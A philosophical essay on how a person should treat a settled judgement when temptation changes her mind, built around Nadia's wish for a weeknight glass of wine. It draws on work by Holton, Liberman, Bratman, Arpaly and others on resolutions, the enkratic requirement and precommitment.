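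Some critics think that rationality must also govern what happens over time. Podgorski (2016) defends such norms, partly because reasoning takes time and can itself be rational or irrational. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replies that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing, but allows that there might be requirements on processes like reasoning if they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement over time, that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. If Nadia intends to visit her mother in August, she must at some point decide which train to take. Perhaps she could reasonably put this off on any given day, but she could not reasonably put it off every day until September.

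Ferrero had already offered a more modest defence of keeping to what one has settled. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012), he first imagines people who can deliberate instantly with full information. They would never need to rely on an earlier decision, because they could work out the answer again whenever they wanted it. Real people have limited time, attention and information, so they store their conclusions and use them later, often without remembering all the reasons. Ferrero calls these stored conclusions "summary attitudes". He argues that a person should keep an earlier intention if

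1. she takes her time and other resources for deliberating to be scarce,
2. she still has the intention in memory,
3. she thinks she remembers it correctly, and
4. she thinks it is still warranted.

He makes an exception when she comes to intend something else that she thinks is equally well supported. He also gives a matching rule for beliefs, which applies directly to Nadia's settled judgement.

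The fourth condition matters most. If Nadia had to reconsider the whole question to find out whether her judgement was still warranted, she would gain nothing by having stored it. Ferrero says that she should normally ask only whether her circumstances for deliberating have improved since she made it. She can answer that at nine without deciding what a glass is worth. She has no new information, she is tired and there is an open bottle on the table, so she is in no better position to deliberate than when she made the judgement.

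However, the rule concerns only attitudes that Nadia has at the same time, even though one of them comes from her past. Ferrero admits this, and Hedden could accept the rule. Ferrero also leaves open whether such rules can deal with strong temptations, and the fourth condition suggests why they may not. A tempted person may sincerely think that her old judgement is no longer warranted, or that she has never been in a better mood to think clearly.

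Bratman wants more than this, as he shows with an example from Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he cannot compare the two values. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders without having learned anything and decides to fight. He acts on something he values both times, so on Hedden's view he has done nothing wrong. Bratman thinks he still governs himself less well over time than if he had stayed. Ferrero, who had criticised an earlier version of this idea, sees nothing irrational in a single switch between options that remain evenly balanced. A habit of switching would waste effort, which would be a reason for a general policy against it but would not make each change of plan a fault.

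Bratman's reply does not refute Hedden either, because the young man either now has the aim of governing himself over time or lacks it. If he lacks it, Hedden can say that he has no reason to care about the break. But the dispute matters less to Nadia, because her reasons are not evenly balanced. On all three views, at nine she should rely on her breakfast judgement if she has good grounds to think she was better placed to judge at breakfast. The views differ over whether she has a further reason to rely on it because it was hers.

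### When the momentary response is better

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned from everyone around him that this is stealing from Jim's owner. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him, and he sets out to report Jim. He meets two armed men looking for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot, so he says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

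The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this episode in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than the moral principles a person holds. Arpaly goes further and thinks Huck deserves credit for what he does. During their weeks on the river, Jim has talked to him, looked after him and worried aloud about his own wife and children. Huck has come to see Jim as a person, though he has never put this into words, and that is why he cannot turn him in. On Arpaly's reading, Huck acts for the right reasons without knowing that they are right.

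Huck goes on thinking that he ought to report Jim, so he does not undergo a judgement shift. His case still counts against the authority of settled judgements, because his momentary response is better than the rule he has accepted all his life. It counts less against considered judgements, because Huck got his rule from his town, much as the landlord got his from his father, and neither ever examined his rule under good conditions.

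In Arpaly's other example, a college student thinks hard about how to get more work done and concludes that he should live like a hermit. He overlooks a good deal that he knows about himself, such as how miserable and unproductive he becomes when he is alone. He then fails to cut himself off from his friends. If he fails only because he is lazy, his failure has no merit. But if he stays among his friends because he is responding to the facts he overlooked, Arpaly thinks he acts more rationally than he would by following his conclusion.

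McIntyre argues in *Is Akratic Action Always Irrational?* (1990) that philosophers condemn akratic actions, which go against a person's better judgement, because they assume that this judgement correctly sums up her reasons. Often it does not, because deliberation can leave out considerations to which she is nonetheless sensitive. Her reluctance to carry out the judgement may be the first sign of the omission, and in that case acting against the judgement may be more reasonable than enforcing it. One may object that she is still in conflict with herself, and that this is a fault whatever she overlooked. That objection depends on whether rationality requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do, but even if it does, she could remove the conflict by correcting her judgement.

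These cases leave Nadia with a practical difficulty, because her reluctance to leave the bottle alone might be like Huck's reluctance to report Jim or the student's reluctance to seek solitude. To tell whether it is, we can ask what each reluctance responds to. Huck would presumably have found it easier to report Jim if Jim had been a murderer on his way to find another victim, and the student would have been less reluctant to seek solitude if he had thrived on it. Nadia's desire for the wine depends on how close it is and hardly at all on what it will do to her. She would want it about as much if her mornings were twice as bad, and a good deal less if someone put the bottle away.

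She could ask this about herself at nine, but Huck could not have asked the equivalent question, because he had no idea that Jim's humanity gave him a reason. Arpaly accepts that people may be unable to tell when they are acting well against their judgement. She distinguishes an account of what makes an action rational from a manual that agents could follow, and claims only to provide the account. Advice to follow your feelings when they are more reliable than your judgement would be useless in a manual, because a tempted person would always think it applied to her.

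### Jam, college courses and too much thinking

If careful thinking can leave out what matters, it might make some judgements worse in general. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 college students who tasted different brands of strawberry jam that trained tasters had already rated for *Consumer Reports*. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings agreed less with the trained tasters' than did those of students who simply tasted and rated the jams. The average correlation was about 0.11, close to no relation, compared with about 0.55 for the students who did not analyse their reasons.

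In their second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a comparison group did neither. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the comparison group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can lead people to notice and rely on poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes can make all the options look about equally good. Peter Mende-Siedlecki and Jay Van Bavel give an everyday example of the first problem in a teaching video based on the jam study. Someone who has to explain her choice of restaurant to a friend reads the reviews and fixes on a detail that is easy to cite but irrelevant.

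Later work offers some support. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted the results of tournament games less accurately after analysing their reasons. These studies extend the idea to new subjects, but they do not repeat the jam experiment. Dewey reports in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* that Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the related evidence, for unconscious influences on decisions, fails to replicate. For example, in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people and did not find that distracted participants made better complex choices than those who deliberated. The claim that distraction helps is stronger than Wilson and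 Schooler's, who compared two ways of judging consciously, so its failure does not refute them. But it is a reason not to rely heavily on one experiment with 49 students.

Even if the result is sound, it does not favour judgements that people make under temptation. The students who rated the jams without analysing them were calm and had nothing at stake. The others did worse because they had to put into words their reasons about a matter of taste, which few people can do well. Wilson and colleagues say that analysing reasons is especially likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to be prominent. Nadia knows a great deal about her mornings, so her settled judgement is fairly safe from the first of these. At nine, however, her feelings conflict with her beliefs and what is open on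 the table gives her a prominent contrary reason, so that is one of the worst times for her to think up reasons.

The study also suggests that listing reasons is not enough to make a judgement considered. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* recounts that Benjamin Franklin advised the scientist Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns. But Franklin added to his own lists over three or four days, as different motives occurred to him, and then waited another day or two for anything new. This gave him a chance to notice in one mood what he had missed in another, which Wilson and Schooler's students did not have.

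### A presumption, and what defeats it

A considered judgement should prevail by default. People who make one have usually avoided the most common causes of error, and if they made it with competence and care, it also represents them better than a verdict that conflicts with most of what they still value. Either advantage can be weak or missing, so other facts can override this default. A merely settled judgement has a weaker claim. It saves a person from deciding the same question every day, and she may reasonably rely on it if she has no grounds to doubt it, but the landlord's thirty years of practice add no evidence for his opinion.

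New information can defeat the presumption. If the doctor's letter attributing Nadia's bad mornings to a medicine arrives at nine, her old judgement loses its main support, and the letter is no less credible because the bottle is open. A consideration she never took into account can also defeat the presumption. A friend's last evening in the country may therefore justify a glass, but the pleasure of wine does not, because she has already allowed for it.

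The presumption also fails if she discovers that she did not judge under good conditions. She may find that she formed her view of weekday drinking while trying to please a teetotal boyfriend. Reluctance that keeps returning in different moods is a subtler sign. Emily, Arpaly's chemistry student, has been unhappy for years, on calm days as well as bad ones. No passing state explains this, so she should treat her unhappiness as evidence that her reviews have missed something. For a single evening's craving, a passing state is a much simpler explanation.

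Finally, a person's values may change. If Nadia came to care less about her job and more about long dinners, her old judgement could be well formed and still no longer reflect her values. She would have to make sure that the change was real, but once she had, neither Bratman's account nor Hinchman's would require her to keep following that judgement.

How strictly she should apply the presumption depends on what she would lose by waiting. If she thinks at nine that her rule may be wrong, she can leave the bottle closed and reconsider on Sunday afternoon. If the rule does turn out to be wrong, she will have missed one glass of wine. That is a small loss for a better judgement, and she doesn't have to decide at nine which of her judgements is correct. Huck could not put off his decision, because the two men were waiting for an answer. If he had followed the judgement he had always accepted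 and thought better of it on Sunday, they would already have captured Jim.

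## What reason asks of the agent at the time

If Nadia leaves the bottle closed until Sunday, she may be failing to do something that, at nine, she thinks she should do, which looks like a fault of its own. Sam seems irrational because he drinks while judging it best to abstain, and someone who abstains while judging it best to drink seems to make the same mistake. Both violate the enkratic requirement, named after *enkrateia*, Aristotle's word for self-control. Roughly, a rational person intends to do what she judges she ought to do.

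This requirement does not apply if Nadia thinks only that a glass is fine, because what is fine is optional. She can think that she may have a glass and go to bed without one. The difficulty begins if she thinks, as tempted people often do, that having it would be better, all things considered.

### Two forms of the requirement

Philosophers state the requirement in two ways:

- Narrow scope: if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
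- Wide scope: rationality requires that you not both judge that you ought to do something and lack the intention to do it.

The narrow and wide forms differ over how someone may resolve a mismatch between judgement and intention. Suppose that at ten to nine Nadia still judges that she ought to leave the wine alone, but does not intend to. Under the narrow form, she must intend to leave it alone for as long as she judges that she ought to. Under the wide form, she can also comply by dropping the judgement, as the self-deceiver does. By nine she thinks she no longer objects to the glass, so she feels no conflict.

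If "judge" in the requirement covers settled judgements as well as momentary ones, she has not complied. She still holds her settled judgement and still lacks the intention that goes with it, and has only stopped noticing the mismatch. But if the requirement concerns only what she is judging at nine, she meets it, and we cannot accuse her of incoherence.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, describes a dispute between John Broome and Niko Kolodny over the wide and narrow forms. Broome defends the wide form because the narrow one seems to let people create obligations just by believing they have them. Suppose the landlord judges that he ought to turn a family away. If rationality then requires him to intend it, and he ought to be rational, it follows that he ought to turn them away. On the wide form, he ought either to turn them away or to stop thinking that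 he should, so he can meet the requirement by changing his mind. Kolodny avoids the conclusion by denying that people have a general obligation to be rational. In his view, anyone who makes such a judgement believes that she has a reason to follow it, but she may have none.

Kolodny also points out that the two forms hardly differ if they describe only a person's state at one moment. They agree about someone who judges and intends, and about someone who judges and does not intend. They differ only about someone who makes no such judgement, who satisfies the wide form but merely does not violate the narrow one. Kolodny is more concerned with how a person may reason when she notices a mismatch between her judgement and her intention. She can reason "downstream", from her judgement to an intention. He denies that she can reason "upstream", from what she intends to a new view of her reasons.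 Nadia would be reasoning upstream if she thought, "I don't have good enough reason to drink this. I'm going to drink it. So I had good enough reason all along." Kolodny calls this kind of reasoning "wishful thinking or self-deception".

Broome takes the requirement to be about states, so for him it does not matter which way a person resolves the mismatch. He has since conceded that neither form of the requirement is quite adequate. Kolodny's view fits Nadia better, because the problem with her at nine is how she became coherent.

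### Giving up a judgement one does not trust

Hinchman thinks Kolodny goes too far, because people sometimes have to revise a judgement to become rational again. In Kolodny's example, someone commits herself to an act and then upgrades her reasons for it. Hinchman considers someone who judges that she ought to act but finds she cannot commit herself. You have concluded, for instance, that you should invite a new romantic interest away for the weekend, and that you should ring now. You reach for the phone and pull back. You may only be afraid, but you may also sense that you are not a good judge of this matter, at least tonight. For a few moments you are akratic, and then you start to wonder whether the call is such a good idea. You have not discovered a reason you had overlooked, and you need not have formed any opinion about your own reliability.

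Hinchman counts giving up a judgement you mistrust as reasoning, because your mistrust responds to the demand that judgement and intention fit together. A bump on the head would also remove the mismatch, but not by reasoning. Rationality requires only that you change either the judgement or the intention. Which one you should change depends on whether the judgement deserves your trust by your own standards, which include feelings and habits you have never put into words. Huckleberry Finn should therefore abandon his judgement that he ought to report Jim.

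This standard is subjective, as Hinchman admits. He imagines a reversed Huck who judges that he ought to help Jim escape, finds that he cannot bring himself to defy the law, and drops the judgement. This Huck reaches the wrong conclusion, but he may have reasoned intelligibly.

Nadia could try to excuse herself in the same way. She cannot bring herself to intend to abstain, her rule strikes her as priggish, and so she drops it. But mistrusting the rule in this way only reopens the question. She still needs reasons to conclude that a glass would be best, and more reasons to conclude that she has given up her view about weekday evenings. She would also have to trust her new judgement, though she herself thinks her judgement about wine is least reliable on an evening with an open bottle.

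### Not reopening the question

Holton's solution is to keep the conflicting judgement from forming. In his later book, as Liberman explains, he treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and the other not to let anything deflect that intention. Nadia intends not to drink before work, and also not to reconsider when someone opens a bottle.

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* distinguishes three things she might do with her resolution. She revises it if she changes it, and reconsiders it if she suspends it while she thinks, so that it no longer counts as fixed when she plans other things. She rehearses it if she reminds herself of it, and perhaps of her reasons, without suspending it. Holton compares a resolution to the bolts on a sluice gate. Someone can safely inspect the bolts, but may not be able to put them back after taking them out just to feel the force of the water.

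People can seldom avoid thinking about a resolution altogether. A runner who has got up at six for months may leave the house without thinking about his resolution, but by then he no longer needs willpower. Someone who has just given up smoking has to notice when she is reaching for a cigarette, so she has to think about cigarettes. Holton therefore recommends rehearsal, though he admits that it easily turns into reconsideration.

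He thinks people can stop the slide because reconsidering takes several steps. If someone asks you not to think of the number two, you will fail, but you can easily avoid multiplying two long numbers in your head, because the answer does not come unless you work it out. Similarly, Nadia may be unable to avoid thinking of a glass, but she can decline to work through the case for having one.

If she declines to reconsider, her judgement does not shift, though she *would* judge it better to drink the glass if she did reconsider. Holton says that the change in a resolute person's belief is merely potential, because she reconsiders neither what to do nor what would be best. She can then leave the bottle alone without acting against any judgement she has made, and she meets the enkratic requirement in both its forms.

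One might object that the resolution seems to create a reason from nothing, as the landlord's judgement did. Holton's example is a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to stop soon but no special reason to stop today. If she has resolved to stop today, having her usual morning cigarette seems unreasonable, but it would have been reasonable if she had resolved to stop next week. Holton answers that the resolution affects whether she should reopen the question, without adding to her reasons against the cigarette. While she reasonably leaves the question closed, she carries on with what she has decided.

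Sometimes, of course, she should reopen it. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, quote the provisional rules that Holton gives in a separate paper. It is rational to tend not to reconsider

- when facing the very temptations that one made the resolution to overcome, or
- when one's judgement will be worse than it was at the time of the resolution.

It is rational to tend to reconsider

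- when one's reasons for the resolution no longer hold,
- when circumstances differ importantly from those one expected, or
- when one made an important mistake in reaching it.

At nine, Nadia meets both conditions for leaving the question alone. But if she starts to think about it, she will probably believe she also meets one of the conditions for reopening it, for example because she now thinks she exaggerated how bad her mornings were. Holton recognises this conflict and thinks people have to learn from experience which rules to stress. He adds that people prone to self-deception should give more weight to the rules against reconsidering.

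### If she has already reconsidered

By the time Nadia says "I have changed my mind", this advice may come too late. If she has compared the glass with the morning and ranked the glass higher, her new judgement is no longer potential, and keeping her resolution would be akratic.

However, Nadia may not have made the ranking she thinks she has. Holton says that such a ranking does not just come to mind. A glass can seem fine to her, and she can say so aloud, before she has compared it with anything. In that case she has only had a tempting thought, which she can still decline to pursue.

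Sarah Paul doubts that anyone can stay in this state for long. In a review that Bruxvoort (2023) quotes in *Resolution and Resolve*, she says that Holton's agent must see her action as up to her, remember her resolution, find the reasons for it comparatively weak, and yet see no open question about what to do. She calls this "bordering on bad faith". The objection holds if Nadia has to pretend that there is no question, but she can admit that there is one and refuse to answer it tonight. Similarly, a woman who never signs anything while the salesman is in the house can find his offer attractive, be unable to fault it, and still tell him to come back tomorrow without deceiving herself.

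Suppose Nadia really has concluded that she ought to have the glass. She can still comply with the wide form of the enkratic requirement by dropping this judgement instead of drinking. She might hesitate, notice the time, and find that she distrusts her conclusion. Once the question is open again, she can leave it open and go to bed. This is Hinchman's upstream reasoning, and she can use it against a momentary judgement just as she can against a settled one. But it will not help her on Thursday, because she feels sure of her judgement then and has no mistrust to prompt her to reconsider.

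She also has a settled belief to keep, and it is harder to see how anyone could hold on to a belief by an effort of will. In *The courage of conviction*, Paul (2015) argues that people can do this and that it can be rationally permissible. Paul discusses "epistemic temptation", in which someone feels pressure to give up a belief while her view of the evidence is temporarily distorted. Some philosophers hold that a rational person's beliefs always follow how the evidence looks to her now. Matthew Boyle and Pamela Hieronymi, for example, hold that saying you once examined the evidence and judged something to be so doesn't answer the question of why you believe it. Paul objects that, on this view, a rational person whose view of the evidence was distorted would have to adopt each distorted view as it came, or else manipulate her own mind as if it were someone else's.

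If Paul is right, Nadia may go on believing at nine o'clock that she should not drink because she judged the matter well earlier, even though she no longer finds her evidence convincing. But the landlord could claim the same permission. When he meets a tenant from the despised district who pays on the first of every month, he may briefly see that his opinion is baseless, and he could treat this insight as a temptation to resist. Nadia is better placed because, unlike the landlord, she can say what is distorting her view.

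### Whether temptation reaches the second intention

Liberman doubts that a resolution of Holton's kind would work. She thinks temptation affects the intention not to reconsider just as much as the intention it protects. Her argument relies on a principle about ends and means. If a person seems to have a reason to pursue some end, and there is only one rational way to pursue it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. Applied to Nadia, the argument runs as follows:

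1. The open bottle makes it seem to Nadia that she has a reason to drink.
2. She can rationally break a resolution only on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to drink.
3. She cannot rationally intend both to drink and not to drink, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to drink.
4. She cannot rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it.
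5. It would be akratic to reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to reconsider.
6. She cannot rationally give that up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider that intention too.

Adding a third intention, not to reconsider the second, would not help. Liberman concludes that, other things being equal, a second intention does not make a resolution any safer. It would if people generally had reasons for not reconsidering that were not also reasons for the resolution itself, but she finds no strong candidate. She does not claim that people never keep their resolutions.

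Nadia does seem to have such a reason, because people tend to judge a temptation badly while they are facing it. This is a reason not to reopen the question at nine, rather than a reason against wine. It would count equally against deciding during a hangover never to drink again. It also applies to resolutions in general, since people make them for occasions when they expect to judge badly. Temptation could make this reason seem weak too, but the open bottle has less effect on her knowledge that it is open than on how much Friday morning seems to matter.

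Liberman proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it. Someone who wants to spend the day at the beach but goes to work instead is not irrational, so the fifth step fails if we replace the second intention with a desire. Desires also come in degrees, which explains why some resolutions are firmer than others. She thinks this desire can survive temptation because it has a separate source. A woman avoiding doughnuts may stop caring about her supper when she sees one, but still care about being the sort of person who carries out her plans.

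Bruxvoort replies that temptation is usually a desire that swamps other desires, and she sees no reason why the desire not to reopen the question should be an exception. She also points out that effective people do not keep every resolution. A runner who never departs from her training plan, for example, is likely to injure herself. Liberman's proposal has a further problem. If Nadia merely wants not to reopen the question, she can reopen it without being irrational, so we can no longer appeal to irrationality to explain what is wrong with doing so.

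### Resolve

Bruxvoort thinks Holton and Liberman both ask too much of resolutions because they misunderstand temptation. Holton describes it partly as an urge, and holds that people change their judgement because they foresee that they will give in. Bruxvoort's example is Vinny, who has resolved to work on Saturday when he hears that his friends are going to his favourite vineyard. He predicts that he will end up going, so he decides to go. Bruxvoort objects that he has answered "What will I do?" when he should have asked what to do. In her view, a tempting desire is part of the person and presents them with apparent reasons. The tempted person cannot then weigh their reasons neutrally, because some have already become more vivid than others.

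Her remedy is resolve, which she regards as a practical virtue that shapes both what people want and how they deliberate. A resolute person takes the long view, remembers why she made her resolution, and mostly wants to do what she has resolved to do. She can cultivate such desires. Someone who dislikes running might at first use her favourite music as an incentive, and then come to enjoy running by paying attention to it.

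Nadia could learn to enjoy a Thursday evening without wine. This would not help her this Thursday if she has not begun, but over time she would sleep better and know herself better. If a glass the night before work hardly ever seemed fine to her, an evening when it did would be much better evidence that she had changed her mind. However, she might also train away a reluctance she could have learned from. If Emily, the chemistry student, had worked at enjoying the laboratory, she might have lost her best evidence that she did not belong there.

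Cohen and Handfield also think that resolve is something like a virtue, but they count it among the capacities that make a person rational. Michael Smith had described two of these capacities, one for judging what is best and one for forming the matching intention. Cohen and Handfield add a third, for stopping or suppressing deliberation. A diner who orders salmon and then sees other dishes go past needs this capacity, or he will keep calling the waiter back.

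Cohen and Handfield's main example is Rosemary, adapted from Frank Jackson. She judges, on religious and moral grounds, that she should not have an abortion, but decides to have one anyway. At the clinic she abandons the decision, only because she is afraid of the pain. She ends up doing what she judges best, but Cohen and Handfield think she has been weak-willed twice. Her judgement did not produce her final intention, so she did what she judged best only by luck. If Nadia leaves the wine alone only because she cannot find the corkscrew, she likewise shows neither good judgement nor resolve.

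### When breaking the rule looks better

Holton defends the habit of not reconsidering on the ground that people who have it do better than people who do not. Cohen and Handfield object that this makes it too easy to be rational. Someone about to undergo a painful procedure is in a poor state to judge, and it is beneficial to tend not to reconsider in such a state. But she has also just learned how frightened she is, and it is beneficial to tend to reconsider in the light of new information. Whether or not she reconsiders, she acts on a beneficial tendency and so counts as rational. We could refine the tendencies until they always led to the right choice, but then appealing to them would add nothing to telling her to do whatever turns out best.

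They compare this with J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best results in general. Smart thought it would be mere "rule-worship" to keep such a rule when someone can see that breaking it would do more good on a particular occasion. By the same reasoning, if reconsidering tonight would turn out better for Nadia, it is hard to see why she should be moved by the general usefulness of not reconsidering.

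Cohen and Handfield's tentative answer is that resolve is part of what it is to be an agent, and not just a useful habit. They quote the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who questions each of his reasons so persistently that he can never begin or finish anything. Even if he came to no harm, they think, his reasoning would have lost its connection with what he does. They then use the example of a would-be jogger to distinguish occasions for changing one's mind:

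| Why the jogger's judgement changes | Example | Should resolve prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Only his position in time has changed | Today, starting tomorrow looks better | Yes |
| His reasons have really changed | He learns that jogging does much less good than he thought | No |
| His reasons never settled the matter | He must run four days a week, but no particular day is better | Yes |

They add that if he seizes on the new evidence because he is lazy, he is still weak-willed. This classification is sensible, but a tempted person has to apply it to her own case. Nadia at nine would say that her reasons have really changed.

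Smart's objection is weaker here than it first appears, because he imagines someone who can see that breaking the rule is better. At nine, breaking it always looks better to Nadia, which is why she needs a rule. If her diary shows that this impression hardly ever lasts until morning, she would be wrong to treat it as knowledge. Keeping the rule is then her best bet that evening, judged by its likely results, so she isn't guilty of rule worship. Smart's complaint would be fair if she kept the rule despite a reason to break it that she could check without relying on her craving, such as a letter from her doctor.

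### Ropes and locked cupboards

Nadia could also arrange things so that her judgement at nine does not matter. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses, roped to the mast while the Sirens sing, the standard example of such precommitment. Economists use the broader term "commitment device", which Bruxvoort explains as an arrangement by which a person makes some of her own future choices more expensive or impossible, and which she would pay something to make. Nadia might keep no wine in the house, or promise her sister $20 for every glass she drinks before work.

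Keeping no wine in the flat protects her even if she is completely deceived. She can believe at night that she has changed her mind, and by breakfast she will have found out that she had not. In the meantime, she does not need to detect the error, distrust herself or resist anything.

But the arrangement works in the same way if her change of mind is real. The ropes would still hold Ulysses if he had learned that the ship was on fire. If Nadia has worked out that late nights caused her bad mornings, she still has nothing to drink. This does her little harm, since she can buy a bottle the next day. But people also bind themselves in ways they cannot easily undo, as Parfit's Russian did with his estates.

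Unlike a rope, a price leaves her free to drink if she has a good enough reason. But whether she pays depends on how much she wants the glass, not on whether her judgement is sound. On a bad Thursday, a craving may make a glass seem worth $30, while a real but mild change of view might make it seem worth $5. With a price between the two, she would drink only on the evening when she is mistaken.

### Waiting until morning

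Suppose that on Sunday afternoon Nadia instead adopts the rule that no revision of her judgement about drinking before work takes effect until the next morning, unless a new fact makes waiting harmful. She also counts a one-night exception as a revision, because she has learned from Ainslie's work that temptation often takes that form.

With this rule, she does not have to work out at nine whether she has changed her mind. She can accept that she may have, and wait. If she thinks only that a glass is fine, waiting does not conflict with her judgement. If she thinks she ought to have one, she can take into account that she may be wrong and that she would lose little by waiting. She will then usually conclude that she ought to wait, so she can keep the rule without being akratic.

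| Nadia's situation at nine | What she does if she applies the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She wrongly thinks that she has changed her mind | Waits, and returns to her usual view by breakfast | She avoids acting on the error |
| She has worked out that late nights cause her bad mornings | Waits, and still thinks so at breakfast | She misses one glass |
| A letter from her doctor blames a medicine | Waits, because the letter does not make waiting costly | She misses one glass |
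| Her oldest friend announces that she is leaving the country in the morning | Has a glass with her | She makes a justified exception |
| She tells herself that a small glass is not really drinking | Drinks, because she sees nothing to revise | The error gets through |

The rule therefore means that Nadia will sometimes wait unnecessarily, but she will seldom act on a change of mind that has not happened. This is worthwhile when all she loses by waiting is a glass of wine. A driver who comes to doubt his brakes halfway down a hill would need a different rule, because waiting could cause a crash.

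She could also abuse the exception. On any evening she could find some small disadvantage to waiting, such as that an opened bottle tastes worse the next day. She can guard against this by deciding on Sunday which disadvantages count, for example only the loss of something she could not have the following week.

Choosing the morning assumes that Nadia judges better then, and even in the evening she agrees that she does. The man who wakes at four and thinks he no longer wants to marry might adopt the same rule, and it would keep him from telephoning his fiancée in the night. But he would be favouring his daytime judgement, and if his calm by day is a way of avoiding the truth, he will put off discovering it every night. If he has the thought on most nights for a month, he should reconsider it by day. Waiting will not improve the landlord's judgement either, because he never begins to revise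 it.

At nine Nadia may decide that the rule itself is silly. On Sunday she can guard against this by applying the rule to itself, so that she cannot give it up until morning either. Liberman's argument applies here too, since the wine that seems to give her a reason to drink also seems to give her a reason to ignore this provision. But to keep the rule she only has to look at the clock, not decide what a glass is worth. If she drinks anyway while she remembers and still accepts the rule, she can hardly tell herself that she is only acting on a new opinion. She will know, as Sam does, that she is drinking when she thinks she should not.
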